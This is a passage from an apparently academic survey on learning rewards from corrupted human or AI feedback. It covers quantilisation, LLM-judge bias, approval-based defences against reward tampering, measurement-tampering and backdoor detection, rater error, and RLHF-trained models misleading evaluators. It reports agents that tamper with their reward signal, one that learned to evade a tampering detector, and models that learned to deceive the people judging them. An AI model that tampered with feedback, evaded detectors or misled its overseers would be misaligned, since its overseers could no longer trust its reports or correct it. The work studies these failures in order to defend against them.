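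These guarantees require the true reward to be among the candidates. Tolerating some corrupt comparisons, as *RoDiF* does, helps keep the true reward in the candidate set, but also enlarges the set and can increase the worst-case loss.

### Choosing at random among good options

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, requires only a score for each option, whereas minimising the worst loss requires a set of candidate rewards. The agent chooses at random among the options that score above a threshold, rather than taking the one with the highest score. An option with a falsely inflated score is then only one of many it might choose.

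Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that can visit every state and stay in any of them. There are N states, at most q of them corrupt. The proof assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that at least a share 1 − δ of the states score at or above a threshold δ.

1. At least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold, and the agent picks one of them with equal probability.
2. At most q of these are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)N).
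3. A corrupt state may be worth 0, but every other state that passes is worth at least δ.
4. The average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold makes the remaining uncorrupted options better but leaves fewer of them relative to the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, and 0.36 if one in 25 is. Under the same assumptions, both agents in the earlier ten-room example could have a regret close to 1.

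Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
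| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The ordinary learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers did much better when there were several goal tiles. With four goals, five of the 25 tiles pass a threshold of 0.8, just enough for the guarantee to apply. The guaranteed minimum is 0.64, and the agent averaged 0.77. With one goal, too few tiles pass. Choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given 0.45, but all three quantilisers got less, perhaps because they did not always find the goal.

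Individual runs also differ widely from these averages. Each agent commits to one tile, so with four goals and one corrupt tile, about one run in five should earn no true reward. That failure rate may be acceptable for a system that makes many small decisions, but not for one that makes a single irreversible decision.

Quantilisation also works badly against a bias that affects most of the high-scoring options. If raters overrate long answers, nearly all the answers above the threshold will be long, and choosing among them at random won't help.

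### Caution and prior beliefs

Minimising the worst loss can be far too cautious, because an absurd candidate counts as much as a likely one. Suppose the chatbot's developers add a fourth reward, under which any answer scores −20 and refusing scores 0, as it does under the other three. Each of the three styles of answer now has a worst regret of 20, while refusing has a worst regret of 10. Under this rule, the developers would therefore choose a chatbot that never answers, however implausible the fourth reward is.

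A Bayesian would give each reward a probability and choose the style with the lowest expected regret. If the original three rewards have a 68% chance that users want speed, 2% that they want completeness, and 30% that they want a clear main point, brief answers have an expected regret of about 0.8 and the summary style 2.1. The Bayesian therefore chooses brief answers instead of the summary style, which was the choice under the worst-case rule.

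The difficulty is justifying the probabilities. Feedback normally corrects a poor initial guess, because rewards that predict it badly lose probability to those that predict it well. But if two rewards predict the feedback equally well, the ratio between their probabilities never changes. A developer who starts out thinking speed 34 times as likely as completeness will still think so after a billion comparisons. Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst-case rule because their learner has a set of possible rewards but no probabilities for them.

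The worst-case rule still requires some such judgements, because someone has to decide which rewards belong in the set. Excluding the fourth reward amounts to giving it zero probability. The rule is easier to defend when the set follows from a stated limit on corruption and the worst outcome is bad enough to justify losing much ordinary performance.

Sensitivity analysis can also show how much the choice depends on the probabilities. If the chance of "clear main point" stays at 30%, speed and completeness share the other 70%. Brief answers then have the lowest expected regret if the chance of completeness is below about 19%, and detailed answers do if it is above about 53%. Between those values, the summary style is best, so a developer who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 50% can agree on what to build.

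## Experiments in which the true objective is known

A method can fit the feedback perfectly and still give the wrong answer, as Dawid and Skene's model did with the toxicity votes. To check whether a method recovers the true objective, researchers test it where they know that objective, usually because they chose it. What we can conclude from a success depends on whether they also made the method's assumptions true.

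### Quality and a taste for elaboration

Language models that act as judges often prefer longer, more elaborate answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate this preference from the quality of the answers, even if we add a term for the preference to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate both together.

In their model, each answer has a quality r and a feature x, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. If the judge sees answer A first, then

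P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c(x(A) − x(B)) + k)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and k is a bonus for whichever answer comes first. Now pick any number d, add d·x to the quality of every answer, and subtract d from c. The quality gap grows by d(x(A) − x(B)) and the taste term shrinks by the same amount, so every probability stays as it was.

Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 62% of the time and order doesn't matter, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 in the judge's scores. The elaborate answer may be better by 0.5, with a judge who adds nothing for elaboration, or worse by 1, with a judge who adds 1.5. Comparing either answer with others doesn't help, because a larger bonus for elaboration can offset lower quality in every pair. The comparisons determine the *apparent quality* r + c·x up to a constant, but not r and c separately.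 They also determine the order bonus k, because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on four openly available models. They used 48 pools of short texts, three per model at each of four sizes from 8 to 40 texts. They wrote each text in a terse and an elaborate version and had the models compare every pair of versions in both orders. They moved c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted everything else, and measured how much the fit worsened in *nats*, each of which makes the data about 2.7 times less probable. The fit changed by 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools, although the largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result for any judge, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

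### When a prior gives the right answer

Software that fits this model still returns a value for c, because it includes a *prior*, an initial assumption that favours values near zero. Xu and colleagues work out which value it returns:

estimated c = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here N is the number of answers, φ is their apparent quality, and λ and 1/τ² set how strongly the prior pulls the qualities and c, respectively, towards zero. With 30 answers, half of them elaborate, and the paper's usual settings of λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the estimate is about 99% of the difference in average apparent quality between elaborate and terse answers, so the method attributes nearly all of that difference to bias. If the elaborate answers are in fact better by 1 on average and the judge is unbiased, the correction removes almost all of that advantage.

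The correction therefore works if elaboration is unrelated to quality, which the main benchmark ensures by design. Each answer describes the Moon in six statements, drawn from 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half of the answers, chosen without regard to quality, also have an authoritative but empty clause after each statement. Every pool contains 30 answers, exactly five of them free of errors. The table shows the share of those five that ranked in the top five based on each judge's comparisons.

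| Judge | Pools | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 to 3 each | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 12% | 8% |

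The correction improved the first five judges by 20 to 32 points, though only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for their individual gains to be statistically significant. Subtracting the average effect of length from each score worked just as well, so the gain comes from the assumption and not from the statistical model. Showing each pair in both orders and taking a vote made no difference, as expected for a bias towards length.

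Results differed on data that was not built to satisfy the assumption. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%. In LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs whose worse answer looks more attractive, adjusting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct labels from 58% to 86% on one subset. But that adjustment used the correct labels to set the weights on these features.

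In simulations, the benefit of the correction fell steadily as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose. The correction began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mostly on how biased the judge was and how many answers there were. When the simulated judge had no bias, the correction lowered the share of top answers found from 86% to 79%.

### Trusted anchors and paired renderings

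A developer can't determine that correlation from the comparisons, but can use a few trusted labels to check whether the correction helps. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. This test requires less information from the trusted labels than estimating the judge's error rates would.

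Redrawing the trusted comparisons 100 times in each of 60 pools gave 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors. With five anchors, the test wrongly turned the correction on twice. With ten or more, it never did, but because there were only 60 pools, the true share of pools with such failures could still be as high as 6%.

However, the test often misses a useful correction. In pools where elaboration was irrelevant to quality, it turned the correction on in only 34% of cases with ten anchors and 59% with 40. The share of top answers found in those pools was 70% with ten anchors and 76% with 40, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. Forty trusted labels cost about ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons, but a developer can spread that cost over many pools of the same kind, as long as the link between length and quality stays the same.

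The second remedy makes c identifiable. If a terse and an elaborate version of one text have the same quality, r cancels when the judge compares them, leaving only c and k. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the comparisons from the 48 pools, giving the two versions of each text a shared quality. The table shows how much the fit now varied as c moved by up to 1 in either direction.

| Texts per pool | Separate quality for each version | Shared quality |
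|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Even at 10.8 nats, the data are about 50,000 times less probable under the worst value of c in the range than under the best. Both columns use the same comparisons, so the difference comes from assuming that the two versions are equally good. That assumption held here because the extra clauses had no content. In practice, a longer version may explain something that the short one leaves out, and the method would then count a real improvement as bias. The comparisons now determine a value of c, but the result can't confirm that this value is right, because the true c of these judges is unknown.

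### Asking about an action the agent did not take

An agent may be able to change its feedback as well as exploit existing errors in it. Everitt and colleagues' decoupled feedback lets an agent learn about one state while in another. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to actions.

The supervisor gives *approval*, a score for how good an action is, taking into account its long-term consequences. The agent can then favour the action with the highest approval without planning ahead. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs the first, asks the supervisor to score the second, and learns only from that score.

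The guarantee covers corruption that adds to the feedback an amount that can depend on the state the agent has reached but not on which action it asked about. Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper, and the supervisor's honest approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering. Tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. An agent that gets feedback on the action it took gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about an action drawn separately from the one it takes, half of its questions about each action are answered while it is tampering. The average answer is 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true gap of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for this kind of corruption, the average update to the policy is the same as with honest approval.

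The guarantee fails if tampering inflates only the feedback about tampering, as it might if an agent persuaded its supervisor that persuasion is good. In the example, tampering would then average 5 and working 1. But if the agent tampers only a fraction p of the time, the average for tampering is 10p, so learning favours tampering only when p is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar effect could protect the method when tampering is rare, but they don't prove it.

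The experiments used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. The table compares agents trained in similar ways, except for those in the first and last rows, which were trained with a different learning algorithm.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
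| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidents. Switching to approval produces most of the improvement, since an agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to seek out the blocks. Asking for feedback on a separate action removes most of the remaining tampering. A second pair of agents showed a smaller drop, from 26% to 12%.

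Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about corruption doesn't hold in this environment, so the method seems to tolerate some violations. The experiment did guarantee accurate approval because the approval came from a network trained on the true reward, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions that never happened. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

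More recently, *MONA* (2025) used approval against multi-step reward hacking. Its main restriction is that approval must not depend on an action's observed outcome, so the supervisor has to judge each action by its expected consequences.

### Several measurements and a trusted subset

Another option is to detect tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network as a detector, and it caught every episode with tampering by an agent it had not seen before. When they then trained an agent with the detector as part of its reward, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

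Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, study a problem in which several yes-or-no measurements are meant to show whether an outcome happened. In a trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the truth. In the rest, all of them can be positive even though the outcome didn't happen. The detector has to distinguish these false positives from real successes without being given the true outcome for any untrusted example.

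In the simplest of the four datasets, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a robber and a protector each run some code. Three measurements check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the printed contents include a diamond. In one fake, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has already added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report the other two measurements. This dataset has eight versions, each with 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs are fakes.

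| Dataset | Measurements | Trusted part | Best detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Programs made of simple actions | Much better than simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Stories in simple language | Better than baselines, far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Three properties of the edited text | A separate set of editing conditions | Better than baselines, well below the ceiling |
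| Correctness of a program | Five to ten test results | Functions of at most four lines | No significant improvement on baselines |

The ceiling is the performance of a similar model trained on the true labels. On the diamond data, none of the detectors came close to this ceiling according to the paper's main text, but four did according to its summary table.

The most promising detector relies on failed attempts at tampering, which leave the measurements in conflict. A language model first learns to predict the measurements. A simple classifier then learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements, using the model's internal state. The detector applies this classifier to examples where every measurement is positive. This assumes that successful tampering resembles failed tampering in the model's internal state.

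Roger and colleagues built that structure into the diamond data and, less strictly, into the stories. In the program dataset, conflicting results often come from an ordinary bug in a function, which may partly explain why the detector did poorly there. But conflicts also arise without tampering in the edited texts, and the detector still beat the baselines on that dataset.

On the stories, classifiers trained only on the correctly labelled trusted examples sometimes did worse than chance at ranking real successes above fakes, because a feature that went with success in the simple stories went with fakery in the harder ones. Friedl and colleagues' theorem shows that perfect training feedback can leave behaviour outside training undetermined, and in these cases the classifiers extrapolated wrongly.

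People designed the tampering actions and the prompts, and GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" outcomes for the stories. None of the fakes came from an AI system trained to beat these detectors, so the data can't show whether a detector would keep working under the kind of training that defeated the one in the block-pushing experiment.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a related method that also starts from a small trusted set. The method makes small random changes to the network's weights many times and records how the error on each example changes. If a new input relies on the same internal processing as the trusted examples, its error should rise and fall with theirs.

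Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on *backdoors*, triggers planted in a network to make it misbehave. For language models, the method scored at least 0.98, where 1 means that every triggered input looks more suspicious than every normal one. It also worked on models trained to hide backdoors from detectors that read the models' internal states.

These tests don't involve sensors, and a backdoor may be easier to isolate than tampering that uses a system's ordinary skills. The method also flags images unlike those in the trusted set, even when there is no backdoor, so it could flag an unfamiliar solution that involves no tampering.

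### Experts who may be noisy or hostile

Sometimes the designer knows who gave each piece of feedback but not who is reliable. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a reward function together with a trust value α for each expert:

P(expert prefers A to B) = σ(α(r(A) − r(B)))

A positive α means the expert's choices favor higher reward, a value near zero means they are random, and a negative value means they favor lower reward. A consistently wrong expert is therefore useful, because the method can reverse the expert's choices.

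Changing the sign of r and of every α together leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that unlimited data determine everything except this sign and a harmless constant in the reward, provided the experts' comparisons overlap enough and the largest trust value is fixed at 1 or −1. The sign depends on how training starts. If the reward model begins at zero and all experts begin with equal trust, the first step amounts to a majority vote on the sign.

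The experiments tested this with simulated experts and a known reward. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs.

| Experts | Starting from zero | Starting from large random values |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The sign-flipped reward fits the choices exactly as well as the right one, so the differences between the columns come from the training procedure. Starting from zero builds in the assumption that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. With ten experts, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs where this assumption was true and usually learned the reversed reward where it was false.

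The same method then trained simulated robots, with one of four experts reversed. On a sweeping task, it reached about 85% success, against 100% for training on the true reward. The best of three rival methods reached about half that rate, but none of them was designed for a consistently reversed expert, since they either treat all experts alike or try to detect individual bad labels. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random experts with a reversed one raised the average score from 263 to 533.

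In the robot tests, no two experts compared the same pair, so the theorem doesn't apply. The experts' feedback was connected only through the single reward model trained on all of it. The success is encouraging, but it depends on how well that model generalises from one expert's examples to another's.

All the main robot comparisons were designed with a reliable majority of experts, and the hostile experts were exact opposites of the reliable ones. Neither condition matches a case where most raters share a taste. If three of four experts favour long answers, their agreement will pull the learned reward towards length, and the fourth expert may lose trust for judging correctly.

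### Teaching raters to follow the assumed model

Designers can try to get raters to follow the preference model they have assumed, rather than look for a model that fits the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this by teaching people the scoring rules of a delivery game, so that the true reward was known, and asking them to compare short clips of a van driving. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50.

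Two common models of how people compare such clips are *partial return*, which adds up the points within each clip, and *regret*, which measures how far the van's moves fall short of the best possible ones. Suppose the van starts ten moves from its destination. In one clip, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. The partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, but the regret model predicts the second, because the first van ends six moves further away than it could have been, and those six moves lose more points than the two coins add.

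Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared several ways of steering people towards one model or the other. In the table, "yes" means that these people's answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's did.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to work it out | 10 | Yes | Yes |
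| Training them in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

The first intervention requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Fatigue may explain why the regret model did not transfer to a new game, since those participants reported more trouble concentrating. The control group also followed the regret model fairly closely to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

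Asking which path had better "immediate outcomes" had a small but significant effect. But in a version of the game with random tunnels, a question worded to promote a third model moved people significantly towards the regret model instead.

When people followed the assumed model more closely, the rewards learned from their answers were usually better, but not always. People who learned the partial return model and used it in the same game gave answers that fitted it much better, yet the resulting rewards performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems with partial return. Raters can therefore answer exactly as the model assumes and still leave the objective undetermined, as Skalse and colleagues' results on clean feedback would suggest.

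The simulations made the choice model true by construction, whereas these experiments could measure how far people departed from it. They still fixed the objective by giving everyone the same scoring rules. Outside a game, training might change what raters value as well as how they report it, and a better fit to the model would not show which had changed.

### What simulated corruption cannot show

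A single simulation can show that a method isn't reliable in general. For example, the runs with three reversed experts rule out any claim that learned trust works whoever the experts are. A successful simulation is harder to generalise from. Hosseini and colleagues ran 66 mixtures of ten experts 100 times each, but every mixture contained the same three kinds of expert. More runs would reduce the sampling error for those mixtures but would provide no evidence about a fourth kind, such as an expert whose bias most of the others share.

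Experiments also usually fix the simulated corruption in advance, whereas training pushes a system towards whichever errors raise its score. The detector that caught every tampering episode of one agent but failed against another shows how different the two situations can be.

Experimenters also decide what counts as correct. They defined the empty clauses about the Moon as worthless, but readers of a real answer may disagree about whether extra detail helps. Because the experimenters settle this question in advance, their simulation can't show whether a method would handle such disagreement well.

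Experiments provide better evidence when real raters or judges answer questions with known answers, because the errors are then real rather than simulated. But researchers can only run such tests where they know the answers, and people may make different mistakes on questions nobody can check.

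## How feedback from human raters and deployed systems goes wrong

Most of the methods above assume something about real feedback, for example that few reports are wrong, that raters make different mistakes, or that error rates stay the same when circumstances change. These assumptions are hard to check because nobody can observe the intended objective. Researchers instead compare ratings with a stand-in, such as another person's rating, the same person's later rating, a model's prediction or an answer key, so what counts as an error depends on the stand-in they use.

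### Disagreement and error

Suppose two raters each pick the better answer in many pairs and disagree on 20% of them. If every pair has one correct choice, exactly one rater is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be as high as 90%, because they may both be wrong whenever they agree. If people can reasonably prefer different answers, the error rate could be zero.

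Agreement near 80% is realistic, since *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way to produce preference data, reports roughly that figure for its human annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagree, using two datasets. Four people judged each of 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five people judged each of 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of these disagreements by hand. The table shows the main causes, and one disagreement can have several.

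| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Only the row on errors covers answers that contain an objective mistake, which some raters may have missed. A developer who counted every minority vote as corrupt would therefore probably overestimate the corruption. But the other rows may also include corrupt ratings, such as those from raters impressed only by length.

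These findings cast doubt on models like Dawid and Skene's, which assume that each item has one true label and that raters depart from it only by mistake. They do not affect the survey example, where θ already allows for disagreement.

Some questions also have more than one good answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. In 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of raters, so a method that keeps only one answer would discard another that most raters accepted.

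That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers accepted by a majority. The participants' written reasons, some of which refer to local or practical considerations, are better evidence that the extra answers had real support.

High published agreement between raters does not show that errors are rare. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for about 40,000 comparisons, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wang and colleagues had first kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair, then removed pairs where even those three differed widely.

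This kind of filtering can create agreement where there was none. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three always match. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, which makes exact matches by chance less likely, and strict criteria to recruit raters. Still, Zhang and colleagues kept every rating in their two datasets and found kappas of only 0.268 and 0.389.

### How often ratings flip

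Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between raters as a cause of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in 59% of cases (17 of 29).

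If people have stable preferences and slip independently each time, 68% agreement means that about 20% of choices are slips, by the same calculation as for two equally accurate raters. For slight preferences, the slip rate is 29%. The sample is small, and these rates may be overestimates because people could also switch to "about the same". Both rates exceed the 12% at which corruption could overturn the survey's majority if every error favoured the same answer. Symmetric slips, however, leave the majority intact.

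Other evidence suggests that raters' errors do not always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 cases.

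Less consistent raters tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. Part of this link may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily use them to select consistent raters.

Software can estimate the share of wrong labels without asking raters again. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

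| Dataset | Who gave the ratings | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People in online forums | 47.8% |

Horowitz and Manski quote a textbook estimate that 1–10% of routine data are gross errors. That range would fit the first three datasets but not the last two, so a developer would need a separate cap for each dataset. But flagged labels are not necessarily wrong, and Pan and colleagues did not check them against true ones. When people are evenly split, a model can't predict their choices, so the tool may flag reasonable disagreement. It can also miss errors that most raters share, because a model that has learned to favor long answers will treat labels that favor them as correct.

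Human preferences can occasionally be compared with a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's preferences between movements of a simulated robot hand with the reward built into the task. The preferences contradicted that reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Because both rates are above one half, reversing every label would be better than using the labels as they are, if the flips were symmetric. But the raters may have judged the movements by something else, such as smoothness, in which case their labels would not be errors about what they valued.

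Flip rates probably also differ between comparisons. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate flip probability for each pair of answers from features such as their length. Their method relies on an assumed link between these features and the flips, because many combinations of true share and flip rate would produce the same reported share. They added the flips in their experiments themselves, so the results don't show how common flips are in practice.

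### Mistakes that raters share

Majority votes and independent-error models can fail badly when raters lean the same way, and there is evidence that they do. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 work in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive (Hosking and colleagues), sycophantic (Sharma and colleagues) or verbose (Kabir and colleagues). According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's views.

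Raters can share a tendency and still disagree a lot. Zhang and colleagues note that raters often favour long answers, yet length was the most common cause of disagreement in both of their datasets. Subtracting the same length bonus from everyone's ratings would therefore correct some raters too much and others too little. Trusted labels and negative controls can still help, because they don't require raters' mistakes to be independent.

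In *TaP*, language models acting as judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. The models' higher agreement could come from greater accuracy or from having learned the same mistakes.

Raters may also pick up habits from the company that manages them. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, raters managed by Scale AI handled the general, scientific and coding prompts and tended to call one answer clearly better. Raters managed by another company, Translated, handled the multilingual prompts, and their ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones but received strong judgements, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

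That dataset showed little sign of position bias, a common worry. On a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the average rating was −0.003. Any bias towards the first or second answer was therefore either very small or offset by something else, such as better models appearing more often in the other position.

Stress could also affect many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who work under sustained strain, for example because they see distressing material every day, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They offer predictions and a protocol for testing them, but do not measure the effect. The public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. Testing the most direct prediction, that this preference grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records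 that only the companies hold.

Hiring more raters would not solve the problem. In their illustrative calculations, 20% of ratings come from people whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. This raises the reported share for that answer by 3 points, no matter how many ratings there are, even if each rater's condition is independent of everyone else's.

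Separately, correlation between raters makes the estimate less precise. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

A developer could look for this effect by randomly varying whether raters see a pair early or late in a shift. Like any use of an instrument, this test assumes that the timing changes how strain affects people's ratings but not what they value.

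### When users choose the questions they rate

Chatbot users rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a user's aims can affect both the prompt and the rating. Suppose medical experts prefer a technical answer 80% of the time, other users prefer one 30% of the time, and experts write 90% of the technical questions. Ratings of answers to these questions favour the technical answer 75% of the time. A system that learned from these ratings would give technical answers to everyone who asked such questions, although most non-experts would prefer something simpler.

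Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people rated answers to one set of prompts for helpfulness and answers to another set for harmlessness. The prompts, answers and original ratings are real, but the ratings for the opposite aim, such as harmlessness ratings for the helpfulness prompts, are synthetic. The researchers also simulated the link between users and prompts by choosing how often a user's aim matched the type of prompt.

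When the two always matched in training, all three reward models tested were just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, barely better than guessing, even though the models received each user's aim as an input. Accuracy improved as the researchers added more mismatched cases to the training data.

The link between users' aims and their prompts also undermines Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem. Developers could break this link by asking some users to rate answers to randomly chosen prompts. If they can't, they need to know each user's aims, which they rarely do, and have enough ratings from people with different aims on similar prompts. Some of the 39% of HH-RLHF labels that Cleanlab flagged may reflect the dataset's two aims rather than mistakes.

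A similar difficulty arises when good qualities tend to occur together. In UltraFeedback, scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions three quarters. A reward model trained on data with a correlation of 0.6 correctly predicted 68% of choices in similar data but only 60% where the correlation was negative. Unlimited data would solve this problem because the two qualities still vary separately, but it would not be enough if they always occurred together.

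### What happens when a system trains on the feedback

Training can magnify a small bias. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a bias raises the reported share for one answer from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this adds 0.12 to the reward gap. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has strength λ, then fully optimising the reward multiplies the odds of producing that answer instead of the other by

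e^(0.12/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Training a model may also change how often people misjudge its outputs. Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then had people judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They lacked enough human ratings of programs, so they simulated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

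| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
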